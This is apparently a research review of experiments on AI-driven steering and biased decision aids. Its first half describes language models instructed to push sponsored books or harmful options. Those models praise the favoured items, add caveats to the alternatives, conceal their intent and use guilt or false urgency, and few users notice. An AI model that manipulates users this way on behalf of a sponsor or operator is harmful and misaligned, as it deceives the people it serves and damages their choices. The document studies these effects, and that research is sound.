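Participants in the chat conditions each talked to one of five language models, assigned at random. Three came from American companies (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two from Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The results did not differ significantly between models.

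### What readers chose

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

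Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books at the top of a search page barely raised the rate above that. The difference between the search page and the neutral assistant could be due to chance, so chat by itself gave sponsors little extra influence.

Instructing the assistant to persuade raised the share of readers choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over chat placement. With one sponsored book in every five, readers were about 1.5 times as likely to choose it as any one of the other four under chat placement, and 6.3 times as likely when the assistant was told to persuade.

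Labels and a warning lowered the share by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, since the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The comparison also spans two separate experiments, because the researchers ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the other two in February.

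In Cain's experiments with jars of coins and house prices, disclosure failed partly because advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed their incentive. The language models, by contrast, used nearly the same sales techniques with and without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The weak effect of the labels must therefore come mostly from how readers responded to them.

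Participants may have had little reason to respond to the label, because the sponsored books were as good on average as the others and cost nothing extra. Someone who saw the label and still took the book was not necessarily making a mistake.

### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues compared how the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in the same conversation. When the models were told to persuade, their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. These descriptions were also more likely to contain superlatives or emotional language (by 96 percentage points) and to link the book to the reader's stated tastes (by 65 points). Plainly false claims, such as an invented award, were rare, and their rates differed by three points.

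The models were also 55 points more likely to add caveats or warnings to unsponsored books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to give them flat, minimal descriptions. These two techniques predicted readers' choices best. Other things being equal, a conversation was 20.9 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice if the model added caveats or warnings to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than if it added them equally often to both.

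This is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which techniques a model used. A reader who was already drawn to the sponsored book may have prompted the model to dwell on it. But if hedging has this effect, checking the claims about a sponsored product would do little to protect readers, since much of the bias would be in what the assistant wrote about the other products.

When the researchers told the models to conceal their intent, the models used most of these techniques less. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the gap in links to the reader's tastes fell from 65 to 33. Concealment also hurt the seller, because the share of sponsored choices fell by about 20 points.

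### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's *detection accuracy* is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, so someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Participants who said they had noticed no bias scored zero.

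The averages are low mostly because of these zeros. Under persuasion, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored.

On the search page, people who reported bias were right about only 24.4% of the books, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy across all participants there was 2.9%, which implies that about 12% of them reported bias. The assistant that concealed its intent was therefore suspected hardly more often than the search page, although it influenced many more choices. We can't tell how many people would suspect an unbiased system, because all five conditions favoured the sponsored books in some way.

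The 35.1% for the labelled condition is harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two in three participants failed to identify the promoted books despite the warning and labels. But a participant who saw every label could still answer that the assistant wasn't biased, perhaps because she thinks of labelled advertising as normal, and she would then score zero without having a chance to name the sponsored books. The researchers themselves suggest that participants may not have connected the labels with the question about bias.

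### A book or a dollar

To find out how much participants valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues let them swap the book for $1. They settled on this amount because almost everyone in a pilot study took $2. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants kept the book, depending on the condition, and no two conditions differed significantly. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the eBooks and paid out their retail price, but nobody knew this while the experiment was running.)

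The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and again offered to swap each participant's book for a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition, a drop of roughly one-seventh, and most people who had chosen the book over the dollar did so again.

Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models created genuine conviction, but the test isn't sensitive enough to establish that. With about 400 people per condition, two shares near 35% have to differ by about 6.6 points to be statistically significant. Persuasion changed the choices of only about a third of readers, so the test could easily have missed a drop of less than about 19 points in the share of those readers who kept their book.

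The drop after debriefing is also ambiguous. Books were sponsored at random, so sponsorship was unrelated to whether a book was a good read, and some participants may have given theirs up out of annoyance. The drop was as large among people who had seen labels throughout. There was also a drop of 3.2 points among those whose assistant had described every book neutrally.

### What the steering cost readers

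Random sponsorship makes it easy to measure influence, but it limits what the experiment can show about harm. The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and the assistant drew them from the five closest matches to the reader's request. So a reader who followed the sales pitch still got a well-liked book on roughly the subject she had asked for.

She may have lost a book that suited her better. If the five books' appeal to her varies independently along a bell curve, her favourite will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the other four will average 0.29 below it. If the assistant talks her into one of those four at random, she loses an average of 1.45 standard deviations of appeal. The real loss was probably smaller, because readers can't reliably pick the book they will enjoy most from a short description, and persuasion presumably works best when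 the sponsored book is already a close second.

Neither offer of a dollar could measure this loss, because participants had not read the books, although the survey gives some indication of it. People in the chat conditions were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page, but they were no more confident that their book was a good fit and no more likely to say they would read it.

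Real sponsors don't choose which books to promote at random. A publisher might pay to promote a good book that few people have heard of, or an overpriced one that it can't sell otherwise. Salvi and colleagues expect promotions to be even more persuasive if sponsors match them to each user's tastes. Matching could also make the steering less harmful if it led users to products they liked.

### Steering that people knew about

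An earlier experiment suggests that people follow a biased assistant even when they know it acts for a seller. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the United Kingdom chatted for ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then made a hypothetical purchase of one of two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers told them that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell certain books, but not which ones.

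The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to favour one novel for half the participants and the other for the rest, and told it not to lie. In one conversation, a reader said she liked fantasy and crime novels most. The assistant acknowledged that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, was closer to fantasy, then recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a refreshing change. Every statement in that advice could be true, but the advice put the seller's preference ahead of hers.

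Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of participants would have chosen the other novel if the assistant had favoured it. This figure compares steering towards one novel with steering towards the other, so it overstates the effect relative to a neutral assistant. If steering helped both novels equally, it moved about 18% of people away from what they would have chosen with neutral advice.

Werner's participants could earn a bonus for correctly answering whether the assistant had tried to influence them and in which direction, but 39% failed to notice the influence. Of those who noticed, 96% named the right direction, so few of them were guessing. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 78% of the participants whom the assistant tried to persuade failed to notice. Werner's participants had an easier task, since they already knew that the assistant worked for a seller and they had only two books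 to consider.

Steering significantly affected people's choices even when they had noticed it. The effect seemed stronger among those who had not noticed, but that difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers asked about steering only after people had chosen, so some may have recognised it only when asked.

### Agents with a hidden incentive to give bad advice

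Both book experiments offered products of similar quality. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave people one good option and three harmful ones. Each of the 233 participants worked through either three purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and an online clothes shop) or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

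For a purchase, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product with few reviews, one that exceeded the budget because of needless features, and one with a low price but costly subscription fees. For an emotional problem, the good option was to deal with it actively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent without reflecting, or blame oneself.

Participants rated all four options, talked with an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral agent was told to help the user. A manipulative agent was told to score points, with 100 if the user preferred a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. A third agent had the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

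| | Neutral agent | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
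| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

*(The abstract gives slightly different rates of switching to a harmful purchase: 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden incentive.)*

The incentive raised harmful switches by about 30 points in both kinds of decision. Adding a list of tactics did not increase them further, and more people became suspicious of the product-selling agent when it had the list. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but their simpler agent also received the user's personality test scores and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities associated with them.

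The researchers also describe participants as largely unaware of the manipulation. This description fits the emotional problems better than the purchases. Among participants making purchases, more than a quarter of those who faced the tactics mentioned a hidden motive without being asked, and more might have done so if asked directly.

Nobody bought anything or acted on the advice, and participants were judging for an imaginary user. People spending their own money might examine a subscription fee more carefully. The neutral agent's results are another reason for caution. Participants switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of purchase decisions even when the agent was supposed to help, so either its advice was often poor or participants did not see these options as harmful.

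### An assistant with no reason to sell

An assistant with no instruction to sell may behave quite differently. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, a November preprint, Tannenbaum (2026) argues that general-purpose assistants advise in the buyer's interest and are bad at selling.

Most of the evidence comes from counting phrases. Tannenbaum searched a database of conversations with GPT models from 2023 to 2025 and found 279 first replies to people asking what to buy. Of these, 22.6% contained a phrase such as "recommend" or "best option", and none contained one such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Among 56 replies to people who more explicitly wanted to buy something, 42.9% contained a recommendation phrase and none contained a transaction phrase.

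GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern in newer answers collected to monitor how often it mentioned certain brands. It used transaction phrases in none of its answers to requests for a recommendation, but in 9.5% of its answers to requests that used words like "buy" or "book".

These counts show that the assistants rarely tried to close a sale, but the advice could still have been biased or persuasive. Tannenbaum did not measure what anyone bought. An assistant can sell a book without mentioning a shopping cart by praising it and hedging about the alternatives, as the models in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did.

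Tannenbaum also gave GPT-5-nano five invented shopping problems, once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. The sales version proposed a next step, such as a trial or a booking, in all five cases, and the assistant did so in two. Each version clearly picked the right product three times. In one case, the sales version recommended a 24-month lease to a buyer who worried about outgrowing an office after six months. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

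Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent, so it stands to gain if shops think they need specialised agents. He cites his own field study, in which Javo turned 21.6% more engaged visitors into customers than a general-purpose model with the same tools. Because the study compared two selling agents, it provides little evidence about whether the general model could persuade people.

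His findings are compatible with those of Salvi and colleagues. Under chat placement, where the models had no instruction to persuade, their descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books were nearly indistinguishable in style. The same models became effective salespeople when their instructions changed. An assistant's record of neutral advice therefore says little about what it will do after its operator gives it something to sell. (Assistants can also learn to flatter users and agree with them without any sponsor, which is a separate problem.)

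### Advertising in chat assistants in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, dated 21 October, reports ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

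According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free and Go plans may see a labelled advertisement below an answer, but not near sensitive topics such as health or politics. OpenAI chooses advertisements by relevance, expected results and advertisers' bids, using the current conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats. Users can avoid advertisements by paying for a higher plan or accepting tighter limits on the Free plan.

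OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems and do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that by default the model can't see them. If so, the advertising system has a biased objective but the assistant does not, and the 61.2% from the persuasion condition can't be used to estimate the effect of these advertisements. Even chat placement, in which a sponsored book appeared among the assistant's own recommendations, mixed advertising with advice more than OpenAI says ChatGPT does.

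Outsiders can't confirm this separation by reading a help page, and users probably wouldn't notice if it failed. Auditors could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and check whether the answers become more favorable to its products or more critical of its rivals.

In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without giving figures. We should expect steady trust if the answers have not changed, but steady trust would be weak evidence that they haven't. Salvi and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with a chat assistant than with a search page even when the assistant was steering them.

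Google had been testing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, in the United States since May 2025. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced an expansion to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom to follow by the end of the year. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) adds that Google promised clear labels and would also show sponsored results after follow-up questions in the United States.

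According to Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%*, Google planned sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers and ads that respond to users' questions. Geo.tv's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reported that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September. If a business can tell such an agent what to sell, the agent's users will be in much the same position as Werner and colleagues' participants, who knew that their assistant worked for a seller.

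## Diagnostic aids that are always wrong about the same kind of case

A diagnostic aid may overlook heart failure in women if it learns from records in which doctors missed the disease. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist, gives this example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The bias is unintended, unlike that of a chat assistant that a company tells to sell a book. The error is a selective shift because the aid can still be right about men.

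Doctors make the final diagnosis, so hospitals count on them to catch such errors. Three experiments from 2022 and 2023 tested whether people catch them. The AI systems used are now outdated, and one was only a set of labels the researchers wrote. The results are still useful because the experiments studied how people respond to wrong advice, not how a machine produces it.

### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

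Sarah Jabbour, Wiens and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. The clinicians worked from descriptions that included each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, they first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, the advice came from a standard model, and for the other three it came from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used most.

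Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of their assessments right. The table shows how far advice moved them from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap therefore highlighted the bones, which lose density with age, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered such explanations obvious and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

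Explanations reduced the loss by about two points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so explanations could have had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss. Heatmaps are also hard to interpret because they show which part of the image influenced the model's output but not why. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone still has to work out that the model is estimating age.

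Heatmaps may add little to good advice either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the second increase was not significant.

The average loss of 11.3 points probably understates the loss on the cases where the models were biased. Each clinician made nine assessments with biased advice (three patients and three diseases), so the loss amounts to about one extra mistake each. If a model was wrong about only one of the three diseases, like the one that diagnosed pneumonia from age, the extra mistakes would fall mostly on the three assessments of that disease, where accuracy would drop by about 34 points. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases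 that patients did not have, as we would expect if they followed a model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80.

### An aid that was wrong about one kind of sample

Jabbour's clinicians saw biased advice about only three patients, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) used a simpler task in which the same error recurred many more times. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark or, for half the participants, if most were light. Everyone practised until they could apply the rule.

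In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, ten each with 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% and 20% dark cells. About half of the students saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI. The labels were right for five of the six mixtures and wrong for all ten samples with 40% dark cells. None of those ten appeared in the first ten trials, so the first ten labels were all correct.

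Students with the aid misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples, compared with 0.69 for students without it. Vicente and Matute write that a large part of the assisted group reproduced the bias, but students in that group overruled the aid on an average of nearly eight of the ten samples. The standard deviation of their errors was 3.17, larger than the average, so a minority of them probably made most of the errors.

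Students who made more of these errors also rated the aid as more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56. They may have followed the aid because they trusted it, but following it could also have produced the high ratings. Students rated the aid after the task, and someone who copies the labels without looking at the cells never discovers that any labels are wrong.

### Errors that outlast the aid

Vicente and Matute switched the aid off or on partway through the second and third experiments, which each had about 200 online participants. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples with 40% dark cells.

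| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: aid, then no aid | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no aid in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: aid, then no aid | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no aid, then aid | 7% | 37% |

In the second and third experiments, people who had used the aid kept making its errors after it was removed. Their error rate halved in the second, but the small drop in the third was not statistically significant.

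Participants who began without the aid classified 93% of these samples correctly on their own, but once they had the aid, they made as many errors as people who had used it from the start. In the second experiment, 58% of the assisted group said they had detected errors in the advice, as did 81% of all participants in the third.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may need time to start paying attention again after relying on the aid, or they may have learned its bias. The data better support the second explanation. A sample with 60% dark cells is as close to an even mixture as one with 40%, so inattentive people should misclassify both. But after the aid was gone, people misclassified only 1–2% of the samples with 60% dark cells, which the aid had always labelled correctly.

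The aid's labels also fit the rule that a sample is positive if at least 40% of its cells are dark. Someone who adopts this rule has lowered her threshold (her "criterion" in signal detection theory) and should also be more willing to call an even mixture positive. Vicente and Matute tested this with five samples that were exactly half dark, which neither the instructions nor the aid had covered. In the second experiment, people who had used the aid classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 for those who had not. In the third, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65.

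People can pick up an AI's bias even when they answer before seeing its advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked participants whether the average mood of 12 faces was more happy or more sad. Participants then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the sets of faces were sad, but the AI called 65% of all sets sad because the researchers had trained it on the answers of earlier participants, who had called 53% sad, and it amplified this small bias.

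Before using the AI, participants called 50% of the sets of faces sad. By the last of six blocks with it, they called 61% sad, even though they gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become significantly more biased. Glickman and Sharot note that learning the AI's bias may be rational for someone who believes the AI is better at the task. That justification is weaker for participants in the tissue experiments, who had an exact rule for telling when the aid was wrong.

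The same kind of learning can help people when the advice is good. In an older experiment, reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked online participants to estimate how likely 50 criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their release before trial. Some participants always saw an algorithm's estimate after giving their own, and others never saw one. Those who saw the algorithm's estimates made initial estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 58% of cases, compared with 52% for those who didn't. Their initial estimates were also distributed more like the algorithm's, although they may just have learned which percentages it tended to give.

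### Recommendations and flags

The way an aid phrases its advice can affect whether people adopt its bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

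The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short examples to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. One group saw its output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". A second group was told that the model had "flagged this call for risk of violence" when it suggested the police, and saw no flag otherwise. Two more groups received recommendations or flags from an unbiased model, and a fifth group had no AI.

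The table gives *odds ratios* for calling the police. The odds are the chance of a call divided by the chance of no call, and a ratio of 1 means race or religion made no difference.

| | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American vs white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others, African-American vs white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
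| Others, Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

If clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, for example, a ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called them on about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. Clinical training did not noticeably protect people from the bias. (The researchers caution that the no-AI group may have looked fairer than it was, since stating a man's race outright may not trigger the prejudices that a name or an accent would.)

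Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their own unbiased judgment, but the evidence is stronger for religion than for race. The published confidence intervals imply that the ratio for Muslim men was significantly lower with flags than with recommendations, both among clinicians and among others. For African-American men, the drop could be due to chance in both groups.

Flags seem to have worked because people ignored them. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds of a call by 2.8 among clinicians and 3.8 among non-clinicians, while a biased flag had no detectable effect on either group. Ignoring flags helps when the model is biased, but non-clinicians also showed no detectable response to flags from the unbiased model. A hospital that switched from recommendations to flags could therefore reduce the harm of bad advice but also lose some of the benefit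 of good advice.

Clinicians did better, because they followed flags from the unbiased model (odds ratio 1.57) and ignored those from the biased one. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have lost confidence in the biased model because it recommended calling the police too often. If so, the clinicians reacted to the number of flags and may not have noticed whom the model was flagging. They might then have followed a model that flagged too many African-American men and too few white men, because the total number of flags would have looked normal.

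### Systematic and random errors of the same size

Vicente and Matute suggest that a biased AI may affect people more deeply than one that makes occasional random errors. None of the three studies can test this. The tissue experiments compared a biased aid with no aid, so wrong labels in any pattern might have produced the same results. Jabbour's biased model was presumably wrong more often than her standard one, and Adam's biased model suggested calling the police more often than the unbiased one, so in both studies the amount of bad advice changed along with its direction.

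Vicente and Matute could isolate the effect of direction by adding a group whose aid is also wrong about ten of the 60 samples, but with the errors split evenly between samples with 40% dark cells and samples with 60%. Both aids would then make the same number of errors, and the errors would be equally easy to spot because the two kinds of sample are equally hard to classify. Scattering the errors across all six mixtures would be a worse test, because anyone can see that an aid is wrong about a sample with 80% dark cells.

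While the aid is in use, this comparison would show whether people follow wrong advice more often when the errors are all in the same direction. People might learn to distrust the aid on one kind of sample, as operators of the pasteurisation plant learned to work around a pump that always ran fast, or they might mistake the consistent error for a rule. After the aid is removed, we would expect the group that saw scattered errors to show no bias, since the advice had pushed it equally in both directions.

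Glickman and Sharot made a similar comparison with a different task, asking 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Participants worked alone for 30 trials, then did 30 with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one gave answers that were 25 points too high on average, and one was randomly too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 30. The errors of the biased and noisy algorithms had the same average size. On each trial with an algorithm, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer.

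| | Average bias in people's own estimates | Average size of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.62 | 15.03 |
| Accurate algorithm | 1.26 | 13.48 |
| Biased algorithm | 2.66 | 14.73 |
| Noisy algorithm | 1.15 | 14.36 |

*(All figures are in percentage points.)*

Participants' estimates moved significantly to the right with the biased algorithm, but not with the noisy one, whose errors were equally large but random. The biased algorithm therefore pushed people's mistakes in a common direction, although individual accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

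The bias of 2.66 points adds little to one person's error but makes up most of the error in a large group's average. If people's errors roughly follow a bell curve, an average error of 14.73 points implies a mean squared error of about 340. The bias contributes 2.66², or about 7, only 2% of the total. Averaging independent estimates from 100 people reduces the variance to about 3 but leaves the squared bias at 7, about two-thirds of the remaining error. A doctor who has picked up a small bias from an aid may do her patients little harm, but a second opinion from a colleague who learned from the same aid will not remove that bias.

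Longer exposure increased the effect. Among 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm, the bias in their own estimates averaged 5 points over five blocks and rose by about one point per block. People also underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, saying that the accurate one had influenced them more, although the researchers found that the two had influenced them equally.

The experiment is a limited test of the general claim. The two algorithms' errors had the same average size, but random errors with a standard deviation of 30 include some very large ones, which may have put people off the noisy algorithm. The results in the table also describe people's own estimates, not what happened when they combined those estimates with the algorithm's. And an experiment with dots doesn't show whether doctors are more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from a biased aid than from an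 equally inaccurate one with random errors.

### How often clinicians give up a correct answer

Recent clinical studies have mostly used real aids, with whatever errors they happen to make. These studies measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice, but the result depends on how researchers count. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines *over-reliance* as changing a correct initial decision after wrong advice, and *correct self-reliance* as keeping it. A rate of over-reliance should therefore compare how many people changed a correct answer with how many kept it, and exclude cases where the advice was right.

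*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes a study in which clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their own. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones, so the aid helped greatly overall. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so bad advice can't explain the change. In the other 13, the clinician gave up a correct diagnosis after the AI disagreed.

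Those 13 cases are 1% of all assessments, but clinicians can only over-rely on advice when they are right and the AI is wrong, which was rare. They rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times and ended up with the correct one in 33 of those cases, so they kept a correct diagnosis against wrong advice at most 33 times. Adding the 13 cases in which they gave up a correct diagnosis makes at most 46 chances to over-rely, so they did so at least 28% of the time.

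*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 7% in pathology, counted over all assessments. In the study, 28 experts, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimates were accurate for about half the images and substantially too high or too low for the rest.

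The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above this threshold, the laboratory may run the test and miss a mutation that affects the patient's treatment. In 38 of 560 assessments, experts who had been right followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In 29, experts who had been wrong moved to the right side. By this count, the aid did more harm than good, even though it brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

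Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts often judge an image differently when they see it again, and no group repeated the task without the aid. Clinicians changed 33 ear diagnoses from right to wrong after the AI had agreed with them, which suggests that changes the AI didn't cause can be common.

Half the images came with a ten-second countdown, which did not make these mistakes more frequent. In these cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with 19 cases in each condition this difference could be due to chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when they were hurried. In a statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it.

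Across all images, experts gave the aid's estimates a weight of 0.44. If an aid consistently overestimated the share of tumour cells by 20 points, the same weight would raise an expert's estimate by about nine points. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave inaccurate estimates less weight, though they did not disregard them.

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and ear specialists behaved similarly. When the AI disagreed with them, otology professors accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. Rejecting an aid's advice helps only when the advice is wrong, and the professors were wrong in 15 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis.

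Seeing an aid fail can reduce unwarranted trust in it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and student radiographers made diagnoses with an imperfect AI system. Even a poorly functioning system could improve their accuracy, but they tended to follow it and did worse in some cases. Their trust in it fell after they saw its feedback.

Some clinical studies can't detect over-reliance. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment with 121 clinicians in which the AI's advice was meant to be correct in every case. It also describes records of 102,059 online consultations, in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. They had access to the list when they chose, so the figure measures agreement, not accuracy. If the AI consistently overlooked a disease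 and the clinicians followed it, agreement would be high and the records would not show the missed diagnoses as errors.

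## Hospital software built around the wrong target

Doctors in the United States have used software with the wrong goal. This differs from software that fails at the right goal, such as a diagnostic aid that overlooks a disease. An opioid maker paid Practice Fusion, a supplier of health-record software, to shape the software's prompts about treating pain. Hospitals used another company's risk score to find patients with the greatest medical needs, although the score predicted how much their care would cost.

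### An alert paid for by an opioid maker

Practice Fusion gave doctors its software for free and earned money from advertisers and drug companies. The company said roughly 30,000 practices came to use it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Drug companies could pay Practice Fusion for *clinical decision support* alerts, which suggest a question, test or treatment while a doctor has a patient's record open.

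One of the companies that paid was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Prosecutors called it "Pharma Co. X" in 2020 but named it in a later Department of Justice filing. According to the department's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, the two companies first discussed a tool to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse. They dropped that idea and built an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which act for longer than immediate-release ones and carry a greater risk of overdose. Practice Fusion proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release drugs, which were less profitable for Purdue. It forecast that Purdue would earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times what it spent.

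Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert. Its sales director and Purdue's director of electronic marketing, neither of them a physician, then suggested changes that would make prescriptions more likely. The Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which sets out the criminal charges, adds that Purdue paid $959,700 from the marketing budgets of its three extended-release brands, and that its marketing staff helped choose the pain questionnaire and the list of treatments. A Purdue physician who approved the alert had earlier listed concerns, including that it "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". Under the written contract, the project was to follow national guidelines and not promote Purdue's products.

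The finished alert had three prompts:

1. Record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient has scored four or more at least twice in three months, or has a diagnosis of chronic pain, complete a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the patient has scored four or more twice within four months, or has chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, write a follow-up plan.

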